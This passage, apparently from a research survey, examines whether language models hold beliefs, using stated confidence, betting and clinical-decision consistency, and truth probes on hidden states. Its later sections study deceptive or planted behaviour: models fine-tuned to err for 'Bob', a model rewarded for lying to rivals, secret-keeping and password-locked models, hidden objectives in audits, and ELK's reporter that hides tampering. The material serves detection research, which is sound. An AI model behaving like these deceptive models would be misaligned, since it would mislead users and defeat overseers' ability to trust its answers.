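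Wagner and Abend recommend asking for a number instead, which they call second-order prediction. A model that aims to be accurate then gains nothing by exaggerating, at least with suitable scoring. For example, if the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), the average penalty for the 70% coin is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5, and 0.30 for stating 1.

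The confidence levels that chatbots state tend to be better calibrated than their token probabilities. They are still too high, according to earlier work reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), perhaps because models imitate how people talk about their confidence. If so, a model could write "70%" because people write "70%" in similar places, with no connection to anything else it does. To test this, researchers have compared stated numbers with each other and with the model's decisions.

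### Probabilities that ought to add up

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models about 24 pairs of events in 2025, such as whether a random day in England would be rainy and whether it would be cold. They asked about each event, about both together and about either one, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. Two of these sums are

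$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B), \qquad P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B).$$

For people, sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms come out near zero on average, while sums with extra plus terms come out too high. The models showed the same pattern, with the equal sums coming out closest to zero. Larger models were more coherent, but none was fully so.

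Perfectly coherent beliefs could lie behind these answers. Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation in which a judge draws $N$ mental samples of an event and combines them with a mild prior expectation that pulls every estimate towards one half. If the underlying probability is $\theta$, the average report is

$$\frac{N\theta + b}{N + 2b},$$

where $b$ is the strength of the prior. With $N = 8$ and $b = 1$, this is $0.8\,\theta + 0.1$. Let the underlying probabilities of "A", "B and not A" and "A or B" be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, which add up correctly. The reports are then 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66, and the second sum is 0.10 instead of zero.

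A model that answered 0.5 to everything would produce a similar pattern of sums, so the sums alone don't support this explanation. But the models' repeated answers to the same question varied, and varied most when they averaged around one half, as the sampling account predicts. (Numbers that must lie between 0 and 1 have more room to vary in the middle anyway.)

Other tests measure how a model responds to evidence. If a disease has a probability of 0.2 and a symptom is three times as common among people who have it as among those who don't, Bayes' theorem gives the disease a probability of 0.43 once the symptom appears. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models' updates departed from this rule. Some ways of getting a model to use evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which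 often did better on the task itself.

Overestimating the strength of the evidence could explain this. Suppose the model states that the symptom is ten times as common among people with the disease, when the true figure is three. Applying Bayes' theorem to its stated numbers gives 0.71. If the model answers 0.45 when asked directly, it contradicts itself but is much closer to the truth. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong somewhere. In this example, replacing 0.45 with 0.71 to remove the contradiction would give a worse estimate, and perhaps a less accurate account of the probability the model would act on.

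*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* reports that models' estimates for a whole population often disagree with their combined estimates for its subgroups, and that the combined estimates are more accurate. An observer who asked only about the whole population would underestimate how much information the model's outputs contain.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable pretrained models update more consistently with the theorem. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), answers from separate conversations frequently broke the rules of probability, while the stronger models' answers within a single dialogue were mostly coherent. Coherence is easier to achieve within a dialogue because the model can see its earlier answers and make later ones fit them, so this difference may not show that beliefs belong to conversations.

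### Betting, searching and backing down

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, compared seven models' confidence with their actions. To check that the models could bet sensibly, they offered them bets on a fair coin with heads priced at 25% or 75%, and nearly all the models bet on the underpriced side. They then asked the models real forecasting questions that had opened after the models' training data ended, and had them bet at the market price. Each model bet on the side consistent with its confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models did so less than half the time.

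The models saw the market price only when they bet, so they might reasonably have revised their estimates after seeing it. That would explain smaller bets better than bets in the opposite direction, since a model that moves from 80% to 65% after seeing a price of 60% should still buy. A more likely source of error is backing the likelier outcome regardless of price. If a model gives an event an 80% chance and the market price is 90%, it should bet against the event, even though it estimates that the event will probably happen. The coin test can't detect this error because neither outcome of a fair coin is likelier.

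In another experiment, models could look up answers to trivia questions but were told to do so only when unsure. They generally searched more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate, and in two cases almost absent. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o and its smaller version were the most likely to defend answers they were confident in and give up those they doubted, while the Gemini models did no better than much smaller open-weight models.

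Good calibration correlated only weakly with consistent action, at an average of 0.17 across the experiments. Pal and colleagues also compare ways of measuring confidence. Token probabilities were off by 0.43 on average, while stated numbers and repeated sampling were each off by about 0.12. Sampling matched the models' actions best, but this doesn't show that it is a better measure, because the sampling figures come only from open-weight models in the experiment with the doubting user, while the figures for stated numbers come from the bets and the searches.

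Pal and colleagues think the measures of confidence and the models' behaviour are probably both at fault. A model's values could also play a part. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering questions when wrong answers carried heavy penalties, even though they could have used their stated confidence to decide when to abstain. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 90%. A model that answers at 60% may be ignoring its estimate, or it may place little value on the points.

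### What clinical decisions add to a stated probability

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) designed tests that don't require knowing what a model values. They showed a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same details and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer.

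Their first condition is that, once the stated probability is known, the model's decision should not help predict whether the patient has the disease. Suppose the model assigns a 30% chance of heart disease to each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it. It diagnoses the disease in 40 patients, of whom 20 have it, compared with 10 of the other 60. The stated probability is right on average, but the condition fails because the diagnosed patients are more likely to have the disease than the rest. The second condition is that as the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient has the disease.

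Yamin and colleagues tested four models on four diagnostic tasks, with 200 patients per task and five repetitions. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To measure the size of the failure, they trained a statistical model to predict the disease from the stated probability, then added the decision as an input. This reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but by only about 5 or 6% for DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5. For two of those three, the margin of error included zero. On the second condition, nine combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with a weaker version, and one failed.

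A model can fail the first condition and still have a single estimate behind its answers. Suppose it estimates a 20% chance of disease for one patient and 40% for another, but states 30% for both because its reports are rough. It will probably diagnose the second patient more often, so its decisions will contain information that its reports lack, even though its decisions and reports come from the same estimate.

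Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, the model's behaviour matches that of some nearly rational agent who really believes the stated probabilities. They note that a sophisticated deceiver could still pass both tests. So could a model that always stated half its real estimate, saying 10% for 20% and 40% for 80%. Its numbers would still group the patients in the same way and put them in the same order, and a different set of values could explain its decisions equally well.

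The same study tested whether a model's stated probabilities were consistent with each other when the researchers revealed or withheld a fact about the patient. The models whose decisions matched their beliefs well were not always the best on this test. A model can therefore, as people often do, act sensibly on stated estimates that don't obey the rules of probability.

### One number behind sixteen answers

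Smolin and Wilder treat a belief as a hidden number that each of the model's answers reflects with some noise. They ask whether one such number per case can predict all of the model's answers about that case.

They used three kinds of case:

- a patient's profile, where the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease;
- a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the werewolves among them, where the unknown is whether a particular player is one;
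- a description of a social science experiment with two conditions, where the unknown is which condition leads to the higher average outcome.

For each of 500 cases in each domain, nine models answered 16 prompts. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve expressed four decision thresholds in three ways each. For example, a threshold of one third could be expressed as a rule to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least a third, as a statement that missing a case was twice as bad as a needless test, or as a bet that gained two points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise.

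Let $z$ be the hidden number for a case, between 0 and 1. In the fitted model, the stated probability varies around an average of $z$, and the probability of a "yes" to decision prompt $j$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}_j)}{P(\text{no}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

Because $\beta_j$ must be positive, a higher $z$ always makes "yes" more likely. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions have 8,192 possible patterns of answers, and without a restriction of this sort, one could assign each pattern its own value of $z$. A single hidden number would then fit even a model that screened patients at random. Under the restriction, a model that followed its thresholds exactly could produce at most 14 of these patterns, because each decision switches only once as $z$ rises.

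Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas on some cases and tested them on others. They inferred $z$ for a new case from the three likelihood questions and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. The main score was concordance, which extends AUC to answers with more than two values. Concordance was roughly 0.8 to 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for weak ones. For the most capable models, predictions remained accurate when the researchers fitted the formulas on two domains and two ways of wording the decision, and tested them on the third of each. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

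They also found that, for the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive value of all the other answers together, measured by how far concordance exceeded 0.5. For example, if the full set of answers gave a concordance of 0.93, the stated probability would have to give at least about 0.89. For weaker models, the stated probability was a considerably poorer summary of the other answers.

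Framing also affected the weaker models, which often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision described in terms of costs or a threshold. Such a model might state a 40% chance and then refuse a bet worth taking at any chance above 33%. Smolin and Wilder's analysis suggests that both answers can still come from one estimate, with a different cut-off for each wording. Risk aversion could be one reason for the higher cut-off. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, was largely free of these effects, and its cut-offs were close to the instructed ones. That match partly addresses the distortion that Yamin and colleagues' tests would miss, because a model that halved its estimates only when stating them would appear to switch at a stated 5% when told to act at 10%.

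### How much depends on the reasoning

Models usually reason in writing before they answer, and the same model can reason differently each time. Smolin and Wilder tested Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases in each domain. For each case, they sampled five pieces of reasoning, and then sampled five stated probabilities after each piece.

Typically, about half the variance in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning the model had already written. If all 25 reports for a patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, reports that followed the same reasoning would still have a standard deviation of about 7.

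The researchers then compared predictions based on answers that shared the same reasoning with predictions based on answers that followed other reasoning about the same case. Answers that shared the same reasoning generally gave better predictions, sometimes much better, but the other answers were usually still useful. This suggests that the trained weights produce a rough estimate, which each conversation develops further.

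### What a sceptic can still deny

For an interpretationist, the strong models' results are good evidence of belief, because one estimate predicts many decisions, including kinds that were not used to fit it. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. A hospital's risk calculator that scored each patient and converted the score into sixteen kinds of answer would pass the test perfectly. So would Block's lookup machine, if its stored replies were consistent.

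The concordance figures may also look more impressive than they are. Almost any sensible system would rank a frail 80-year-old with diabetes and a healthy 25-year-old in the same order on every question. High concordance across varied patients therefore shows less about whether a model applies one precise estimate to two similar patients.

It is also unclear whether the hidden number is the model's estimate of how likely the patient is to have kidney disease or its estimate of what a competent doctor would write. The two would be nearly the same for most patients, so they would predict nearly the same answers. To tell them apart, researchers would need cases in which the model had reason to think that doctors were wrong.

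In all three domains, the prompt contains the evidence, and the model computes an estimate from it. A fact learned in training, such as the capital of Australia, is different because a model might output it under some wordings of a question but not others. A single hidden number would also fit a model very well if it consistently gave false answers and adjusted its reports and decisions to match, but the number would describe the belief expressed in those answers rather than the model's actual belief.

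## Comparing outputs with internal states

A model that answers a factual question wrongly may lack the fact, or may have stored it and failed to produce it. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by training probes on hidden states, and several have reported that a probe gets the right answer more often than the model does. Such a result shows that the outputs lack information found in the hidden states only if the probe does better than any prediction that could be made from the outputs. Most studies have compared the probe with just one or two numbers taken from the outputs.

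### How researchers train a probe

To train a truth probe, researchers give a model statements that they have labelled true or false, and record a hidden state for each one. They usually take it from the end of the statement, because a hidden state reflects only the text up to its own position. The simplest probe turns the hidden state $h$ into a probability,

$$q(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

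and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the number $b$ until $q$ is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The model itself doesn't change.

If a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can generally fit any labels on up to 4,097 statements, even random ones. Accuracy on the training statements therefore doesn't show that the hidden state encodes what the labels describe, so researchers test probes on new statements, preferably about new subjects.

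A probe that passes such a test shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models questions such as whether a picture contained a blue sphere. Their probes could also recover the number and colours of the other objects, which the models didn't need for a one-word answer.

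### Early truth probes and the word "not"

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels. It pairs each question with the answers "yes" and "no" and looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two, $q^+$ and $q^-$, make

$$\big[q^+ - (1 - q^-)\big]^2 + \min(q^+, q^-)^2$$

as small as possible. The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. Probes of this kind turned out to be slightly more accurate than the models' own answers.

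The formula has no term for truth. If a probe fits it perfectly, so does the reversed probe, which gives true answers a low score and false ones a high score. This is the same ambiguity as between truthful speakers and consistent liars, and resolving it takes a few labelled examples. Labels that settle which probe is reversed don't rule out every alternative. A probe could instead track whether most people believe a statement, since that also usually changes when the statement is negated.

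Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes on about 6,000 statements labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". The statements covered six subjects, and they trained the probes on five and tested them on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this with a larger model and got accuracies between 69% and 88%. They then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes were right about only 37% to 41% of the negated science facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original science facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

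Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences. For instance, a probe might detect whether the subject and the rest of the sentence belong together. "Earth" and "orbit the sun" belong together with or without "not", so such a probe would accept both "Earth orbits the sun" and "Earth does not orbit the sun".

The failure may also depend on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple statements in layers 4 to 10 classified similar statements almost perfectly but misclassified almost all negated ones, while probes in middle layers worked on both. Levinstein and Herrmann had tested only layers near the end of the network.

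Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that truth probes could transfer between different subjects, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with those of classifiers given only the wording. Probes trained on comparisons between numbers classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with 97% accuracy, while a classifier given only the wording scored 49%. That is hard to explain unless the model represents something like truth across subjects. But when the training set contained only "larger than" statements and the test set only "smaller than" statements, the probe was right 7% of the time on a model with 13 billion weights and 55% of the time on one with 70 billion. A probe that had only learned to detect whether the first number was larger would get every statement in this test wrong.

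### Three kinds of disagreement

Suppose a model answers yes to "Is Sting a police officer?" with a probability of 0.70, and a probe gives the answer no a probability of 0.9. It is tempting to say that the model is lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, sorted such disagreements by how confident each side was, and distinguished three kinds:

- In confabulation, the model is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
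- In what they call "deception", in quotation marks because they make no claim about intentions, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
- In heterogeneity, the model does better on some questions and the probe on others.

They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models from 2019 and 2021, on three collections of questions. The results for GPT-J were:

| Questions | Model's answers | Probe | Both combined |
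|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (factual claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Most disagreements between the probes and the model's outputs were confabulation or heterogeneity, and "deception" was common only on CREAK. The probes did better largely because they were better calibrated. When the model was confidently wrong, the probe was often just less confident.

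The comparison favours the probe, which learned from many labelled examples while the model was given none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled examples, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. The same imbalance affects more recent work. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 1,600 requests to predict which of eight kinds of capability each one called for, and the probes were right more than 92% of the time. The models did substantially worse when asked to classify the requests after four examples. But the labels follow conventions, such as counting "Find a hotel" as only looking something up even if the user means to book. A probe can learn such conventions from 1,600 examples more easily than a model can from four.

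The BoolQ and CREAK accuracies in the table also look suspicious. GPT2-XL and GPT-J both scored exactly 61.8% on BoolQ, where about 62% of the answers are yes, and close to 50% on CREAK, where about half the claims are true. A model that answered yes to every BoolQ question and called every CREAK claim true would score about the same. Accuracy alone can't show whether such a model fails to distinguish true claims from false ones, or ranks them well but uses the wrong cutoff.

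Liu and colleagues used one prompt format for each experiment, and thought that better formats would probably change the results, especially on CREAK. But even with the same prompts, the complete output distribution contained everything their probes found, because the probes read the last layer. The theorem about linear identifiability implies that anyone with all the next-token probabilities could compute the same score. Fedzechkina and colleagues observed something similar in practice. From the logits for "yes" and "no", they could recover little besides what affected the answer, such as blur in the picture. From a longer list of logits, they could also recover the size and material of the sphere, which the question hadn't mentioned.

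### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues replaced the comparison of single answers with a comparison of rankings. Let $A$ be the set of right answers to a question $q$, $B$ the set of plausible wrong ones, and $S$ any method of scoring answers. The model's knowledge according to $S$ is the share of pairs that $S$ puts in the right order:

$$K_q(S) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a, b) \text{ with } S(q,a) > S(q,b)}{|A| \times |B|}.$$

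One then averages over every way of wording the question. A score is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can also use hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if the average $K$ of some internal score exceeds that of every external score by a significant margin.

One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, scored the candidates as follows:

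| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

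P(True), the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct, did much better here than the probability of writing the answer. It was the best external score for every model and every type of question. The probe still beat it. Over the whole set of questions, the probe's average $K$ was higher than that of the best external score by 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. (A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would be 40%.)

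The definition requires the probe to beat every function of the output probabilities, but the researchers tested only three: the probability of writing the answer, a version adjusted for length, and P(True). They also used only one wording of each question. They probed whichever layer worked best, so linear identifiability may not apply, but some untested function of the probabilities might still have done as well as the probe. The study is good evidence that probes outperform the usual ways of reading a model's outputs. It doesn't establish hidden knowledge as defined, which no study could do by testing only a handful of external scores.

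On 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe gave its top rank to a right answer that the models never produced and that the researchers had to add to the candidates. That share falls to 7.2% if the right answer must also have had a probability below 1%. Choosing by the probe raised accuracy from 21% to 24% with the answers the models did produce, and would have raised it to 32% if they had also produced the added ones.

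Some of the 9% could be luck. A random ranking would put the right answer first about 5% of the time if a question had 20 different wrong candidates, but only 1% of the time if it had 100. The probe's training may also have raised the figure, because the probe could have learned partly to prefer clean, standard names like those in the dataset. Its correct examples were the models' most probable answers, while its incorrect ones were sampled at high temperature, which produces odder text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the probe ranked "BMW" second from last even though it is a clean name and was by far the most likely answer.

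### Asking in a different way

A thousand samples from one prompt cover only a tiny part of a model's output distribution. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the article up to that point, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it. For example, a model might say correctly where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning. With reasoning, the models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't know directly.

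Part of the gap between encoding and knowing follows from the definitions, because a model must pass only one of two tests to encode a fact but all four to know it. If a model passed each test independently on 90% of facts, it would encode 99% of them and know 66%. The article may also contain clues that let a model infer the fact. Even so, the results show that many facts missing from a model's answers to one prompt appear in its answers to another. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems readable only from a model's internals may also appear in its answers to a different prompt.

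The second prompt doesn't have to contain useful information. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, and on another from 45.7% to 55.4%. The extra tokens apparently give the network more steps to retrieve the answer. Real reasoning helped more, mainly because it brought up related facts. In some cases, it nearly doubled the share of questions answered correctly at least once in 100 samples.

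Neither study used the three models from the 2025 experiment, so nobody has shown that reasoning would bring out the answers those models never gave. But the second set of questions in *Thinking to Recall* came from the same source and covered four kinds of fact with similarly unguessable answers, so at least some of the 9% seem likely to appear under a different prompt.

### A threshold in the wrong place

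In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, whether the conclusions of 1,200 logical arguments followed from their premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change, such as an added "not" or two swapped nouns. The model answered YES every time. But a probe on layer 18, tested only on forms of argument that weren't in its training data, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964.

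The model's logit margin of YES over NO separated valid from invalid arguments with an AUC of 0.887. A model can rank arguments well and still answer YES to all of them. Suppose the margins are 3.6 and 3.2 for two valid arguments, and 2.7 and 2.3 for two invalid ones. The valid arguments have higher margins, but all four margins are above zero, so the most probable answer is always YES. Subtracting 2.93 from each margin gives the right answer in all four cases. Villuri and colleagues fitted roughly this offset to the real model, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on forms of argument they hadn't used for fitting.

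A better prompt had nearly the same effect. The average margin had been 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Adding four worked examples to the prompt brought it almost exactly to zero, largely preserved the order of the arguments, and raised accuracy to 81%. Letting the model reason before answering raised accuracy to 90%, about the same as the probe's.

Someone with only the output distribution would need a little extra information to find the right threshold. Setting it at the median margin worked as well as fitting it, but this requires knowing that half the arguments are valid. The four worked examples also included correct answers. Reasoning required neither those answers nor knowledge of how many arguments were valid.

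Within the same model family, the probe's advantage over the logit margin shrank as models grew, from 0.076 with 600 million weights to 0.010 with 4 billion and 0.008 with 8 billion.

Villuri and colleagues generalise from this to three explanations for a model whose answers are no better than guessing:

| Regime | Logit margin | Probe | Remedy they propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks cases well | Ranks cases well | Move the threshold |
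| Concealed | No better than chance | Ranks cases well | Read the hidden states |
| Absent | Little better than chance | Little better than chance | None |

The small model was mostly miscalibrated, but the probe detected a little information that the margin didn't. The balance between the two was different on a second task, in which an ant moves around a grid and the model has to say whether it ends up at a stated position. The wrong positions were the correct endpoints of other paths, so identifying them required following the moves. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was almost no information to detect. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.59 and the probe 0.70, a larger gap than on the logic task.

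"Concealed" here means that the information can't be read from the difference between two logits after one prompt. The logits of other tokens, or the same two logits after another prompt, might contain it. The wording of the prompt certainly matters. When the researchers asked the 4-billion-weight model to answer YES or NO, the AUC was 0.979. When they asked it to answer with an arbitrary letter instead, one order of the options gave an AUC of 0.03, which means the model ranked the arguments almost perfectly in reverse. That result fits none of the three regimes.

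It is also unclear how far the probe was detecting validity. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe could still pick out the valid conclusions with an AUC of 0.817, presumably because the changes that produced the invalid conclusions had made many of them implausible. For conclusions with swapped roles, where both versions used the same words, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The hidden states therefore contain information about whether the argument is valid, mixed with information about how plausible the conclusion sounds.

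Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the logits. This may well be true of studies that compared a probe's accuracy with that of the model's answers. But a misplaced threshold can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because $K$ depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change their order. Their models also had 7 to 9 billion weights, a size at which the gap on the logic task was tiny. The difference is probably due to the task, since an argument's premises are in the prompt, whereas the model has to recall the maker of the Volvo B58 from memory.

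Other studies have found a similar problem with the scale of a model's reports. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a probe and a forecasting model's stated confidence ranked its forecasts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But the stated confidence was too high, and forecasts the model gave about a 93% chance came true only 70% of the time. Someone who knew this could correct the numbers without looking inside the model.

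There is some evidence that a model's internal states can hold information that is missing from its usual outputs. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) gave three models questions that nobody can answer, and the models often made up the same confident reply every time. No standard output-based measure of uncertainty detected this much better than chance. A probe on the last layer of Llama 3 also fell to chance, but a probe on an intermediate layer found a weak signal, as we would expect if the later layers had discarded the information. However, this result only covers outputs after these particular prompts, and asking the model whether the question has an answer might recover some of the information.

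### Two reporters

In all these experiments, researchers could check the probe's findings against known answers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider what happens when nobody can check. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by predicting what a camera will show after each plan it could carry out. Some plans lead to a picture of a safe diamond because the diamond is safe, and others because a thief has tampered with the camera. To predict the picture correctly in the second case, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering.

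The AI's developers add a second component, a reporter, which reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. This training could produce either a direct translator, which reports what the AI's internal state implies about the diamond, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. Because people are always right on the training cases, the two reporters give identical answers and perform equally well. If people sometimes made mistakes on those cases, training would favour the human simulator, because it would reproduce the mistakes.

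The reporters' output distributions differ. When a thief tampers with the camera in a way no person could notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there. But developers who have only one reporter and don't know whether the diamond is gone can't tell from its answer which reporter they have. Asking more questions helps only if people can check some of the answers on which the reporters differ. The developers could ask what the camera would show if a jeweller examined the diamond, which might expose a fake diamond but not tampering that would also make the camera show a successful examination.

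Researchers have looked for a training method that favors the direct translator but have so far found no complete solution. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the AI's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, in which the reporter uses that state only as a source of random numbers for choosing among scenarios a person would find believable.

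A truth probe is a simple reporter, so it raises the same difficulty. If every training label is both true and what people believe, the labels can't determine whether the probe has learned to detect truth or human belief.

### Models with planted errors

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models whose outputs can conflict with their internal states. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he accepts $23 + 45 = 78$ and rejects $23 + 45 = 68$. They made 96 such models from eight base models and twelve sets of questions.

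They trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, and then tested them on Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes mostly continued to track the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, they trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best method's average AUC was 0.79. That is about three quarters of the way from the AUC of a probe that matched Bob's answers (0.53) to that of a probe trained and tested with Alice (0.87). In later layers, probes sometimes tracked the model's answer instead.

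This is encouraging, but the training made the hidden states more likely to retain the truth, because the same weights also had to produce correct answers for Alice. A model trained only to answer as Bob might not compute them. The networks also retained Bob's answers, not just the correct ones. Probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts tended to keep tracking Bob's answers in Alice's prompts, so the hidden states seem to have contained what each character would say, whichever one was speaking.

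A wider set of prompts would have exposed the difference at once, because the model answers correctly when "Alice" replaces "Bob". An investigator who didn't know about the names would first have to discover them, and could then use a few easy sums to find out which character was reliable.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) tested the same idea on a model trained with rewards to deceive. The prompt states a secret number, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model earned a reward for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, and after training it misled the rival in every test. A probe trained to read the secret number from conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. This low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth, because a probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000.

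The secret number and the answer the model should give are always the same in conversations with allies and always opposite in conversations with rivals, so a probe trained only with allies could be detecting either. With rivals, an AUC of 0.006 for the secret number is therefore also an AUC of 0.994 for the answer the model should give. In another model, two probes that were both perfect on new conversations with allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Testing a probe on honest conversations therefore can't show what it will detect in dishonest ones, and training it on both requires labelled examples of deception.

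The probe's accuracy also doesn't show that the model used the information the probe read. In the model that always deceived rivals, changing the hidden states along the direction of the perfect probe made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths and layers Jayabahu tested. The probe may have been reading just a copy of the number from the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to infer the number by comparing the lengths of two queues. Probes could read it only from deeper layers, which suggests that the network had computed it, but none of the models deceived rivals reliably in that version. In the original game, changing "rival" to "ally" would again have revealed the answer.

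The right prompt is less obvious when a developer trains a model to keep a secret from everyone. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tests methods that need no access to hidden states, including trick questions and having the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its secrecy training may have less effect. *AuditBench* (2026) compares tools for finding many kinds of planted behaviour and describes an earlier exercise in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective without being told what to look for.

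The right prompt can also be practically impossible to find. Suppose a quirky model answered correctly only after a ten-token password, instead of after the name Alice. Its complete output distribution would still include the correct answers, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there would be $10^{50}$ possible passwords. A probe might recover the answers without the password. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe with correct labels on Bob's prompts, it separated right from wrong answers at the last layer with an AUC of 0.86, almost as well as on Alice's. Because this was the last layer, an investigator with all the next-token probabilities could fit an equivalent formula without reading the hidden states or finding the password. They would still need labelled questions, and on questions that nobody could check, they wouldn't know whether the formula was tracking the truth or what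 people believe.
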